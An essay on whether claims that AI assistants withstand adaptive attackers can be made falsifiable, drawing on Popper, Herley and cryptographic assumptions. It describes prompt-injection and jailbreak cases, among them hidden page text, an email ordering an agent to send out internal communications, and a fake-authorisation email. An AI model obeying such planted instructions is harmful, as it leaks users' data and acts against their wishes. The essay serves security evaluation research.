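# Can Claims That AI Systems Withstand Adaptive Attackers Be Made Falsifiable?

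## What a robustness claim says and what an adaptive attacker does

A robustness claim states that a system keeps some property when someone tries to make it fail, as when a locksmith says that a lock withstands picking. AI developers make such claims about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and about agents, which are language models that can also read email, browse the web, run code and spend money. They usually claim that the system will not do what an attacker wants. Whether a test could show such a claim to be false depends on how attackers behave, which ordinary product testing can mostly ignore.

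### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most of these claims concern two kinds of attack. One is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user's wishes. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, and the page's owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI systems to praise his brand of stock cubes. If the summary praises the stock cubes, the injection has worked. It can work because the model receives her request and the page as one stream of text, in which nothing reliably marks which words carry authority. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an early version that was nearly as mild, in which someone edits a Wikipedia article to include directions for any AI agent that visits. The serious versions have the same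 form. Anthropic's July 2026 system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the agent summarising it to send out all recent internal communications.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a homework tutor never to give finished answers. A pupil then asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the tutor writes the play. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the developer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. Jailbreaks mostly aim at content that could harm the public, while injections tend to harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

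A defence is whatever the developer adds to stop this. The easiest kind to add is an instruction, such as a sentence in the model's prompt telling it to ignore orders found in web pages, or a second copy of the user's request placed after the untrusted text. Extra training takes more work, because the developer has to generate many attacks and train the model to behave properly when it meets them. A filter is a separate program that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack.

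The remaining kind of defence restricts what the model can do after it falls for a trick, as it sometimes will. For example, when ChatGPT is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, a mechanism that OpenAI calls Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. OpenAI argues that spotting a well-made injection is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, so designers should plan for some attacks to succeed. Most products combine several of these defences, so a claim about a product differs from a claim about the model alone, though people often use the same name for the product and the model.

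### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. A tester takes a list of injections that worked on some earlier model, runs them against the new one and counts the successes. This takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and every model gets the same test.

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against a particular defence. If a filter blocks pages containing the words "ignore your previous instructions", the attacker leaves those words out. Nasr and colleagues recall that when developers first tried adding short commands such as "browsing: disable" to a model's prompt, attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Most adaptive attacks today run as a loop. The attacker, who may be a person or a program (often another language model), proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, and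 uses the most promising ones to propose the next batch. An automated attack is not necessarily adaptive. Researchers often take an attack algorithm from earlier work and run it unchanged on a new defence with little computation. Nasr and colleagues count that as a failure to adapt, because nobody fitted the search to the defence.

*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attempts to jailbreak two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Static obfuscation, which disguises a request by a fixed recipe, almost always failed. The strongest adaptive method, a search that branches out from its more promising attempts, broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests. The gap between static and adaptive attacks can be far wider. Nasr and colleagues built attacks for twelve published defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of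 the time against most of them.

Developers now largely accept this view, at least in what they publish. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and it reports adaptive tests as well. But tests described as "adaptive" can differ widely. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacking tool, Shade, from the security firm Gray Swan, practised on the same scenarios used in the test, but against earlier models. It then applied what it had learned to Opus 5. Such an attack is much harder to withstand than an old list of injections, but probably easier than one from an attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself.

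### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the defence

Security engineers long ago stopped relying on attackers' ignorance of the defence, even if real attackers seldom know which one they face. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second is that the system should not demand secrecy and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English version that Gantmann and Akhawe reprint in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

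The reason is that any secret can leak, so a system should have as few secrets as possible, and its owners should be able to replace them quickly. Two correspondents can agree on a new key overnight, but they cannot replace the design of a cipher machine that quickly, and an enemy who captures one machine compromises all the others. As Petitcolas notes on his website, the principle only requires designers to treat the method as public while they create it, so they do not have to publish it. An AI company can therefore keep the workings of its filter secret, but it should not count that secrecy as part of the filter's strength.

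If anything, the principle applies more strongly to AI defences than to ciphers, because most AI defences have nothing that corresponds to a key. When attackers discover a filter's blind spot, the developer can patch it, but attackers can probe the patched filter in the same way. They don't need to steal anything first, since anyone with an account can send texts to a public assistant and read its responses. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computation as well as knowledge of the defence, arguing that a test should reflect the strength of the defence and not the limits of whoever attacked it. They do allow a defence to rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as ciphers do, but a day on a cluster of graphics processors is too little to count.

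Anthropic points out, reasonably, that its adaptive tests favor the attacker, who can tune attacks on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with every further try. This is a good reason to expect less harm in practice than the test figures suggest, but a weaker reason to trust a claim of robustness, because an attacker could learn the setup at any time without any change to the system.

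### Why past attacks are not a sample of future ones

Ordinary testing in machine learning depends on sampling. To test a speech recogniser, engineers draw recordings at random from the kind it will be used on. If it gets 3% of them wrong, it will probably get about 3% of the next million wrong, because speakers do not choose their words to defeat it.

Attackers choose phrasings that work. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase an injection and an assistant falls for exactly one of them. A tester who tries 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing that one and reporting no successful attacks. An attacker who finds it will use it every time. He can put it on a public web page, and Anthropic says of such attacks that a single planted text can compromise any agent that processes it. The failure rate over all 1,000 phrasings is 0.1%, but that figure is almost no help in predicting what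 will happen when a user's assistant opens that page.

Collections of past attacks are also biased, since people keep the ones that worked on the systems of their day. For one of the benchmarks in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic started from a public attack competition, removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. This is a sensible way to collect strong attacks, but the resulting percentages apply only to those 1,130. Removing duplicates matters because a larger set of attacks from a red team (people whose job is to attack their own side's system) may contain one attack repeated many times, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz also reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

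Attackers also change their methods as defences improve. OpenAI observed that once models stopped obeying blunt commands planted in web pages, attackers began to use social engineering, drawing on the pretexts that con artists use on people. In one case from 2025, outside researchers wrote an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, in which they assured the assistant that it had full authorisation to look up employee records. The attack worked half the time in testing. Tests using only the older, blunter commands would not have revealed this weakness.

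### Falsifiability

Karl Popper gave the standard account of what makes a statement testable. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that experience must be able to refute a scientific statement, even if it can never prove one. He wrote that seeing any number of white swans does not justify the conclusion that all swans are white, whereas one black swan refutes it. A statement is therefore falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it. Statements that something exists can be proved by one example but are hard to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which nobody can refute by failing to find a unicorn in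 some particular place. "There is an injection that beats this assistant" has the same form, so a tester who looks for such an injection and finds none has not shown that none exists. Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes.

### "This assistant resists prompt injection"

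That sentence is typical of what developers and journalists write. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", quoted the remark on his site. The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, based on a result of zero successful attacks across 129 test scenarios.

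The claim "this assistant resists prompt injection" allows for some working injections, whereas a single black swan refutes "all swans are white." The Opus 5 card itself records working injections, yet nobody took Cherny's remark to be refuted, because "very hard" also allows for some. Before anyone can say what would refute the claim about resistance, whoever makes it has to specify at least which assistant, which attacker, how many tries, and what counts as resisting.

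A robustness claim needs to specify the model's safeguards and environment as well as its name, because results vary with both. The headline figure of zero successful attacks is for Opus 5 working in a browser with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. With those safeguards off, attackers succeeded in 11 of the same 129 scenarios when the model reasoned at length before acting. In coding tasks, they succeeded in 4 of 40 even with a filter running. The difference was larger for an older model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that it withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while on a graphical desktop without safeguards, the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The assistant can also change after the test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues complain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies update their models silently,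 so outsiders cannot tell which version they are testing.

A robustness claim needs a threat model to specify which attacker it covers. The threat model states assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For example, an assistant may withstand an attacker who sees only its replies but not one who can inspect the model's internal numbers.

The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The number of tries matters because these two shares can differ widely, and the second grows as the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covered an earlier model against which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. The word "resists" fits the single-try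 result much better than the hundred-try result.

It can be hard to say whether an assistant resisted an attack. If a web page tells it to praise stock cubes and it leaves them out of its soup summary, it has plainly resisted. The result is less clear if it praises them but warns the user that the page contained odd instructions, or if it tries to send a private file but is stopped by a filter before it finishes. Jailbreaks are harder still to judge because somebody has to decide whether a piece of free text is harmful, and Rando and colleagues argue that this makes the measurement subjective. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker announced that he had jailbroken it, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Two parties can agree on every word a model produced and still disagree about whether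 it was jailbroken, unless they defined "jailbreak" before the attack began.

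## Which security claims an observation can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) proves that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, although one successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is sufficient. Robustness claims, such as the claim that an assistant resists prompt injection, are claims of sufficiency, so a test can refute them, though people often word them so that no test could.

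### The systems that will avoid harm

Herley starts with $Y$, the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A system can be anything that protects something, such as a password, a laptop's software or an AI assistant. He does not define a bad outcome, and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens. If a thief guesses a password and empties the bank account, that password was not in $Y$. A password that nobody has guessed so far may be in $Y$, but someone could still guess it later. Membership depends on the whole future, so nobody can ever observe that a system belongs to $Y$, and Herley calls such a set untestable.

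A prediction that something will happen, with no deadline, can be confirmed but never refuted. Herley's example is the prediction that somebody will guess a six-character bank password. He reports using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the prediction, because the guess may still come.

Likewise, the assistant that summarises soup recipes could read ten thousand web pages without obeying a planted instruction and still obey one on the next page.

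### Why nobody can refute "you need X"

Much security advice has the form "you must do X to be secure", which means that everything in $Y$ does X. To refute it, someone would have to find a system in $Y$ that doesn't do X. Systems that don't do X are easy to find, but nobody can show that any of them is in $Y$, so no observation can refute the advice, whatever X is. Herley put this more plainly in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017). If he tells you that your computer is insecure, you can't prove him wrong even by saying that the best experts have examined it and called it impenetrable.

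No observation can refute the claim that an email agent needs an injection filter to be safe. If a company runs an agent without a filter for three years, or even thirty, and nothing goes wrong, the filter's vendor can still reply that nobody has seriously attacked the agent yet.

One result is that defences pile up, because a new or even imagined attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to a manager who proposes removing a control. Colleagues will say that the system is now less secure, and she cannot refute them. The rules can even become impossible to follow together. Using a different random password for each account protects the other accounts when one leaks. But Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and passwords of ordinary strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which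 is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

### Why one attack can refute "X is enough"

"X is sufficient for security" means that every system that does X is secure. Because people can observe harm, they can refute this claim by finding one system that does X and comes to harm anyway.

People can easily go from claiming that a defense is sufficient to claiming that it is necessary, because the same evidence seems to support both claims. Suppose a developer puts a second copy of the user's request after the web page, and injections stop working. This is some evidence that the second copy is enough. She may then claim that every assistant needs one. Her results fit that claim equally well, but if it were false, no observation could show her that.

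A robustness claim is a claim of sufficiency. A developer who says that her assistant resists prompt injection means that its training, filters and other built-in defences are enough to stop it obeying planted instructions, not that they are the only defences that would work. If a web page then gets the assistant, set up as she described, to praise a brand of stock cubes, her claim is false. Her claim covers the whole future, as the vendor's does, but a single event can still refute it. The same event would prove the opposite claim, that the assistant will obey a planted instruction some day.

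*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes security claims in terms of mathematical logic. Roughly, a $\Pi_1$ statement says that every case on an endless list passes a mechanical check, and a $\Sigma_1$ statement says that at least one case does. "No exploit exists" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, so one exploit refutes it and no number of tests can establish it. The paper concludes that only a proof could assure safety, which is right if the claim covers every possible attack. A claim about a fixed list of attacks would need no proof, since a tester could run the whole list, but users would learn little from it about an attacker who writes a new attack.

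An observation can refute the claim "this assistant never obeys planted instructions", so the slogan that security claims are unfalsifiable is wrong about it. But the claim is usually false. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 records injections that worked, and few developers would say "never" about any assistant that reads the open web. They reasonably make weaker claims instead, but these are often worded in a way that makes them impossible to refute.

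### Conditions that stretch

Adding a condition that nobody can verify weakens a claim. Herley's example is advice that begins "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". Nobody can convincingly show that an attacker was motivated enough, so nobody can show that the advice failed. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare such claims to the saying that "no true scotsman puts sugar in his porridge". Scots who leave out the sugar count as evidence for the saying, but a Scot who adds it can't refute the saying because he is then not considered a true Scot.

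*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) defines robustness as the ability to withstand "deliberate attacks by capable adversaries". Sceptics and developers can both stretch the word "capable". A sceptic can dismiss a failed attack by saying that the attacker was not capable enough for the failure to be evidence of robustness, and a developer can dismiss a successful one by saying that it took far more skill than she had meant by "capable". Developers also often say that a system withstands "realistic" attacks, and they can always call a successful attack unrealistic afterwards.

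A claim can also cover more than anyone tested. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) stresses that evidence of robustness under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. A developer might test only hidden text in web pages and then advertise that her assistant "resists prompt injection". If someone breaks it with a calendar invitation, she can say that her tests never covered calendars. That answer would be fair if she had limited the claim to web pages at the start.

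Herley describes a common sequence in which designers list the goals a system should meet, the system meets them all, and an attacker then does something nobody had listed. This refutes the claim that the listed goals were sufficient. The designers usually respond by adding the new attack to the list. Herley points out that in doing so they admit their real aim was to avoid harm, and the list was only a stand-in for it.

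Assumptions about attackers also differ in whether an observation could refute them. If the developer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot work out what her filter looks for, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake. But suppose she assumes that attackers can do something, such as get a copy of the filter. According to Herley, no observation could refute this, because attackers who have not done it may still do it later.

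Kerckhoffs's principle that the enemy knows the system is one of these irrefutable assumptions. A developer who treats it as a forecast about real attackers could spend money defending against knowledge that no attacker will ever have. In a test the assumption is harmless, because the tester can make it true by giving the attackers a copy of the filter.

### "More secure" than what?

Developers often say that a new version is more secure than the old one instead of making an absolute claim. Herley asks what would refute such a comparative claim. The obvious way to check is to compare outcomes for people who use a security measure and people who don't. If the users come to more harm, the measure makes things worse. But if the two groups fare about the same, the measure's defenders still have several ways to explain the result away.

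When a security measure makes no observable difference, its defenders can say that it is a backup, like lifeboats, which don't change a voyage unless the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers had an easier way in and did not need the one that the measure closed, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would have to follow millions of users for several years to see any difference. Each of these explanations may be true in a particular case, but if the defenders are always ready to accept one of them, no result could refute their claim.

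A developer can also make "more secure" true by definition. If we define a password's strength as the number of guesses it withstands, a long password is stronger than a short one, but that doesn't tell us whether thieves guess passwords or steal them in some other way. A developer can do the same with a benchmark for AI systems. If "more robust" just means a lower attack success rate on a fixed set of recorded attacks, anyone can check the claim, but it applies only to those attacks.

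Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. For instance, a developer might claim that the same attacking program, given the same number of tries, will get the new version of a system to leak a file in fewer of forty scenarios than the old version. This is narrower than a general claim of security, but a test can refute it. If the program does equally well against both versions, the developer was wrong about those conditions and cannot reply that the measure helps only in circumstances that did not arise.

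### Rates

Many robustness claims are about rates, for example that planted instructions succeed in at most 1% of attempts. A single success does not contradict such a claim, and strictly speaking neither do ten in a row, since very unlikely things sometimes happen. So the developer and the tester need a rejection rule, agreed before the test, that sets how many successes will count as a refutation.

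Suppose the tester and the developer agree to reject the claim if four or more of 100 independent attempts succeed. If the true success rate is exactly 1%, there is about a 2% chance of four or more successes, so the developer runs only a small risk of an unfair rejection. If the true rate is 5%, the tester will see at least four successes about 74% of the time, so the rule misses a rate five times too high in roughly one test out of four. A different threshold would make one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. Without an agreed threshold, the developer can call each new success a fluke.

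Real attackers' attempts are not independent, because attackers reuse whatever works. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that adaptive testers look for difficult cases, so their results cannot show how a system performs on average. A claimed rate means little without a description of whose attempts it counts.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that anyone comparing assessors has to fix the rate that a certificate excludes, the period of deployment it covers, and the minimum frequency with which a system that nobody is attacking should receive one. Without that minimum, an assessor could look strict by refusing every system.

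Some statements that look like robustness claims only report past results. "Attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios" describes a finished test of Opus 5, so a new attack cannot refute it. A claim about future attacks would have to add that attackers of some stated kind will keep failing. The Decoder went further in its headline, writing that the model "may have solved" the problem, but a working injection would not contradict that either.

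### "Everything gets broken"

Sceptics often claim that attackers will eventually break every defence, and plenty of past evidence supports them. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, notes that attackers have often undermined machine-learning defences soon after release. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the twelve defences they attacked.

The prediction that attackers will eventually break a defence, like the prediction that somebody will guess a password, has no deadline. A successful attack would confirm it, but even a filter that held for twenty years would not refute it, because a sceptic could still say that attackers need more time.

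The sceptic might retreat to saying that every defence *can* be broken, whether or not anybody ever does it. This is no easier to test because, as with "unicorns exist", failing to find an example doesn't refute it. It is also false if taken literally, since an assistant that never reads web pages is completely safe from instructions planted in them. The sceptic can fairly reply that he meant useful assistants, but he then has to specify how useful an assistant must be for his claim to apply.

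*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) discusses nine reasons why flaws can survive any method of looking for them. One is that nobody knows in advance every property that matters. For example, in 2018 Google gave Android phones a cropping tool that only marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped and left the data in the file. Researchers noticed in 2023. Until then, anyone who cropped a credit card number out of a photo could have been sending the number to everyone who received the picture.

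Böhme concludes that people must, in general, assume that exploitable flaws exist in "any sufficiently large software system". "Sufficiently large" is as vague as "sufficiently motivated", since anyone can say that a system that holds up was too small. The assumption is still a sensible rule for designers, because those who plan for a break lose less when one happens. OpenAI gives similar advice about prompt injection. But designers can follow the rule without treating it as a prediction that evidence has confirmed.

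A sceptic can make a falsifiable prediction by naming a system, an attacker and a deadline, as in "Five experienced people will get this assistant to leak a file within 90 days." Hacking contests provide natural deadlines. At Pwn2Own in 2024, as Böhme recounts, Manfred Paul broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. A prediction made beforehand that all four browsers would be hacked there could have been wrong, but would have proved correct.

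The sceptic can use the history of broken defences to decide how confident to be, but it probably overstates his case against a well-tested defence. *Agentic AI Security* attributes the failures mainly to a lack of thorough testing against adaptive attacks. If that is correct, most of the record concerns defences that nobody had tried hard to break before publication. A defence that has survived months of determined attack should have better odds of holding, though it is hard to say how much better.

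*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* treats the developer's claim and the sceptic's claim as rival statistical hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the system has no failure modes, so one failure refutes it. The "auditor's null" is that a particular auditor's strategy will eventually find a failure. This is much narrower than the sceptic's claim that "everything gets broken", and because it concerns a single strategy, one can ask how quickly that strategy should succeed if there is a failure to find. If that question has an answer, a long search without success is evidence against the auditor's null. Otherwise, no unsuccessful search can refute it, just as none can refute the sceptic's claim, because a failure might still be found later.

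### Whether claims should have to risk refutation

All of this assumes that a good claim is one that evidence could refute. Researchers who want to make computer security more scientific disagree about that, and two papers from 2017 take opposite positions.

Herley and van Oorschot think that security researchers neglect lessons that the other sciences learned long ago. They complain mainly that people confuse what follows from definitions with what happens in the world. For example, the claim that a 128-bit encryption key is more secure than a 64-bit one is true by definition if "more secure" means "longer", but then it implies nothing about theft. If "more secure" means that thieves will succeed less often, the claim depends on what thieves do, and a longer key does not stop a thief who copies it from its owner's computer. For the same reason, they say, a mathematical proof of security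 holds in the real world only as far as its assumptions do.

They also complain that researchers leave their assumptions unstated and therefore never check them. In the late 1970s two researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose something close to random. The pair also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what users chose. About thirty years passed before studies showed that the character rule did not have the predicted effect. Getting people to state their assumptions is apparently difficult. The organisers of one workshop spent three years trying to make authors write down their hypotheses, and found that if they enforced the rule they would have no papers to present.

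Herley and van Oorschot want researchers to try to refute claims with severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. One of their examples is a study of people whose employers or universities made them change their passwords regularly. The researchers showed that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones, which undermined the reason for the policy. Herley and van Oorschot also argue that an attack is interesting if people believed the system was secure, and much less so if everyone already thought it was weak. They therefore think that anyone who publishes an attack should specify which belief it refutes.

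Spring, Moore and Pym replied later that year, in *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), that this was good advice based on outdated philosophy. They associate falsification with logical empiricism, which began in Vienna between the world wars and had changed beyond recognition by 1970. They argue that evidence can conclusively refute only statements with a precise logical form, which most useful statements in biology or sociology lack. They add that Popper offers no help with designing reliable observations or choosing a framework to reason in, both of which they consider more important than falsifiability.

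They instead recommend explanation by mechanisms and structured observation, which includes case studies as well as experiments. Explaining something by its mechanism means showing what its parts are and how they interact to produce the result. They mention a meter that shows users how strong their new password is. In a laboratory, people who saw the meter chose better passwords, but in a longer trial with accounts that mattered little, it made no detectable difference. It is more useful to ask what differed between the two settings than to conclude that "meters improve passwords" is false. The likely difference is how much people cared about the account.

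The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both want researchers to state their assumptions, and both think it is a mistake to treat physics or cryptography as the model for all security research. Herley and van Oorschot even include an appendix on the problems with falsification. One problem is that a prediction can fail because of faulty measuring equipment or a wrong background assumption. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that refuting evidence is definitive, and Spring and colleagues are right to object to that claim.

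Suppose the soup assistant's summary praises the stock cubes. Before declaring the developer's claim false, a tester should check that the filter was on and that the claim covers the version he tested. He should also check whether the visible part of the page praised the cubes, because an accurate summary might then mention that praise. These checks take some work, but the developer and the tester can agree on most of them beforehand, so the developer cannot keep inventing excuses.

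Spring and colleagues also ask what there is to refute in security. They are right that somebody has to decide what a system is allowed to do before anyone can say that it went wrong. If the user had asked the assistant to pass on the page's recommendations, for example, it should have praised the stock cubes. This is a reason to settle the policy before the test, so that anyone can then read the summary and see whether the assistant broke the policy.

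The main disagreement is about what deserves the most effort. Herley and van Oorschot would have the developer write down, before any testing, which result would make her withdraw the claim. Spring and colleagues would have her find out why the assistant ignored the planted line. It may treat everything on a web page as information and never as an order, or it may have learned only to distrust white text on a white background. Either would explain a test with no successful attacks, but only the first predicts that the assistant would also ignore the same line written in black.

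Spring and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because an explanation, unlike a bare claim, helps the tester decide what to try next. But the explanation needs testing too. A developer who offers the reassuring explanation that an assistant "knows whose orders to follow" should still have to specify what would show that explanation to be wrong.

Böhme borrows from Popper and from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who argued that even mathematical theorems improve as people find counterexamples to them. Böhme thinks security claims should develop the same way. A developer protects a system by some method, and somebody finds a successful attack. She repairs the system, works out why her method missed the attack, and improves the method so that it catches the most general version of that attack. Then everyone looks for the next one. Böhme compares the method to a fishing net that is useful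 even though some fish will always slip through, and that fishermen can mend where the fish got out.

He also thinks Herley and van Oorschot are too gloomy about the gap between proofs and the real world. He agrees that a proof cannot guarantee how a real system will behave, but argues that each successful attack shows where the proof's assumptions were wrong and so helps narrow the gap.

After the stock-cube page worked, a developer who followed Böhme would block that page, ask why her filter and tests had both missed it, and change both to deal with any page that tells the assistant what to recommend. This is probably the best way to improve the assistant, but it can make the claim unfalsifiable. If she keeps saying "our assistant resists prompt injection" after every repair, and quietly excludes whatever attack worked last time, no attack will ever refute the claim. She can avoid this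 by recording that the old claim was false and making a new one about the repaired version.

Böhme's procedure also has no natural end. In the version he works out for formally verified software, it stops when nobody can find another counterexample. But he points out that a system may appear secure only because nobody has yet had a good enough reason to attack it.

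## Stating a claim so that a test can fail it

After repairing her assistant because it praised the stock cubes, a developer has to decide how to word her next claim. Cryptographers faced this problem long before AI developers, and they word a security claim by describing a contest that some attacker could win if the claim were false.

### Challenges in cryptography

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who says her new way of signing messages is secure as long as nobody can solve a certain new mathematical problem. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this assumes any less than "this signature scheme is secure". To address this, Naor ranks assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false.

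A cryptographic assumption can state that, for problems of size $n$, no attacker who computes for at most time $t$ succeeds with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Factoring is a simple example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but recovering them from the product seems to be very hard. Someone who relies on this difficulty can publish a product. If a stranger sends back the two primes, anyone can check them by multiplying, without trusting the stranger.

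A challenge with a single product may not expose a false assumption. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred, but one product in fifty is easy to factor. The assumption is then false, but a randomly chosen product would fail to show this 98% of the time. Naor therefore gives the solver roughly $1/\varepsilon$ products and requires them to factor only one, which they can choose.

Naor's grades depend mainly on how much work the checker has to do. The assumption that factoring is hard is "efficiently falsifiable", because the challenge is short and the check is quick even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The assumption behind RSA, a widely used cipher, is "falsifiable", because the best challenge Naor could find is a list of about $1/\varepsilon$ problems, or about a million problems when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

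The claim that a signature scheme is secure is only "somewhat falsifiable". The attacker may choose each message to be signed after seeing the earlier signatures, so nobody can publish the whole challenge in advance. The checker has to run the attacker's program, answer its signing requests and see whether it forges a signature.

Robustness claims about AI systems can probably reach only this lowest grade, because an adaptive attacker also chooses each attempt after seeing the replies to earlier ones.

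Some assumptions are too hard to refute to fit any of the three grades. One of Naor's examples has the form "for every program that does this, there exists another program that does that". To refute it, a critic would have to produce a program of the first kind and show that no matching second program exists. "We can patch any injection" has the same form. Finding a new injection does not refute it, because there may be a patch that nobody has thought of yet.

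*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) uses a simpler definition that is easier to apply to AI. An assumption is falsifiable if we can model it as a game between an attacker and a challenger that can efficiently decide whether the attacker won. Nearly all common assumptions in cryptography meet this definition.

A falsifiable assumption can still be a bad one to rely on. In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) complain that their field had acquired many new assumptions that were hard to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. They propose a way to classify assumptions as safe or unsafe, guided by the principle that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports. Mathematicians were trying to factor large numbers long before anyone built a cipher on the problem,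 whereas only people interested in Alice's scheme would work on the problem behind it.

AI developers can't base their security claims on the difficulty of a well-studied problem, as cryptographers can with factoring. "This assistant resists prompt injection" is an assumption about the assistant itself, so nearly all the evidence for it has to come from attacks on that assistant or similar ones.

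### The game for an AI system

The AI version of the game has a challenger, an attacker and a judge. The challenger sets up the system, chooses the user's request and decides which parts of the input the attacker may write. The attacker practises within a budget and then submits a text. The system runs, and the judge checks what it did against a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand. In cryptography the challenger can also be the judge, because judging is usually just arithmetic. With AI systems it helps to make the judge a separate role, because developers and attackers often disagree about who won.

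The developer can then state her claim as follows:

$$\Pr[\,a \text{ wins } G \text{ against } S\,] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every attacker } a \text{ in class } A \text{ with budget } B$$

Here $G$ is the game and $S$ is the version of the system. To refute the claim, a tester needs to find just one attacker in the class and run enough games to show that the attacker's chance of winning is greater than $\varepsilon$.

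The probability covers whatever varies from one play to the next, such as which web page the challenger picks and the randomness in the model's output. It does not cover the choice of attacker. The claim has to hold for every attacker in the class, so a developer who reports only the average success rate across attackers has tested a different claim. Suppose 100 people attack the assistant, 99 never win, and one wins every time. The average success rate is 1%, but the claim is false even if $\varepsilon$ is 50%.

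### What goes wrong when a term is missing

If the developer does not specify $S$, she can dismiss any successful attack by saying that it was on a different version. $S$ includes the model, its safeguards and its tools. Because a hosted assistant can change overnight, she should keep the tested version available, or at least record which version each attempt targeted.

The class $A$ is the part of the threat model that describes the attacker's knowledge and powers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that without a threat model, claims about defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Describing the attacker with a vague word such as "capable" can make a claim unfalsifiable. A claim is trivially falsifiable if the attacker may do anything, because he could then rewrite the user's request or alter the model.

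Much depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With white-box access, he sees the whole model, including its parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. He can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output.
- With black-box access to scores, he can send inputs and see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, but he can't see inside it.
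- With black-box access to text only, he sees nothing but the finished reply.

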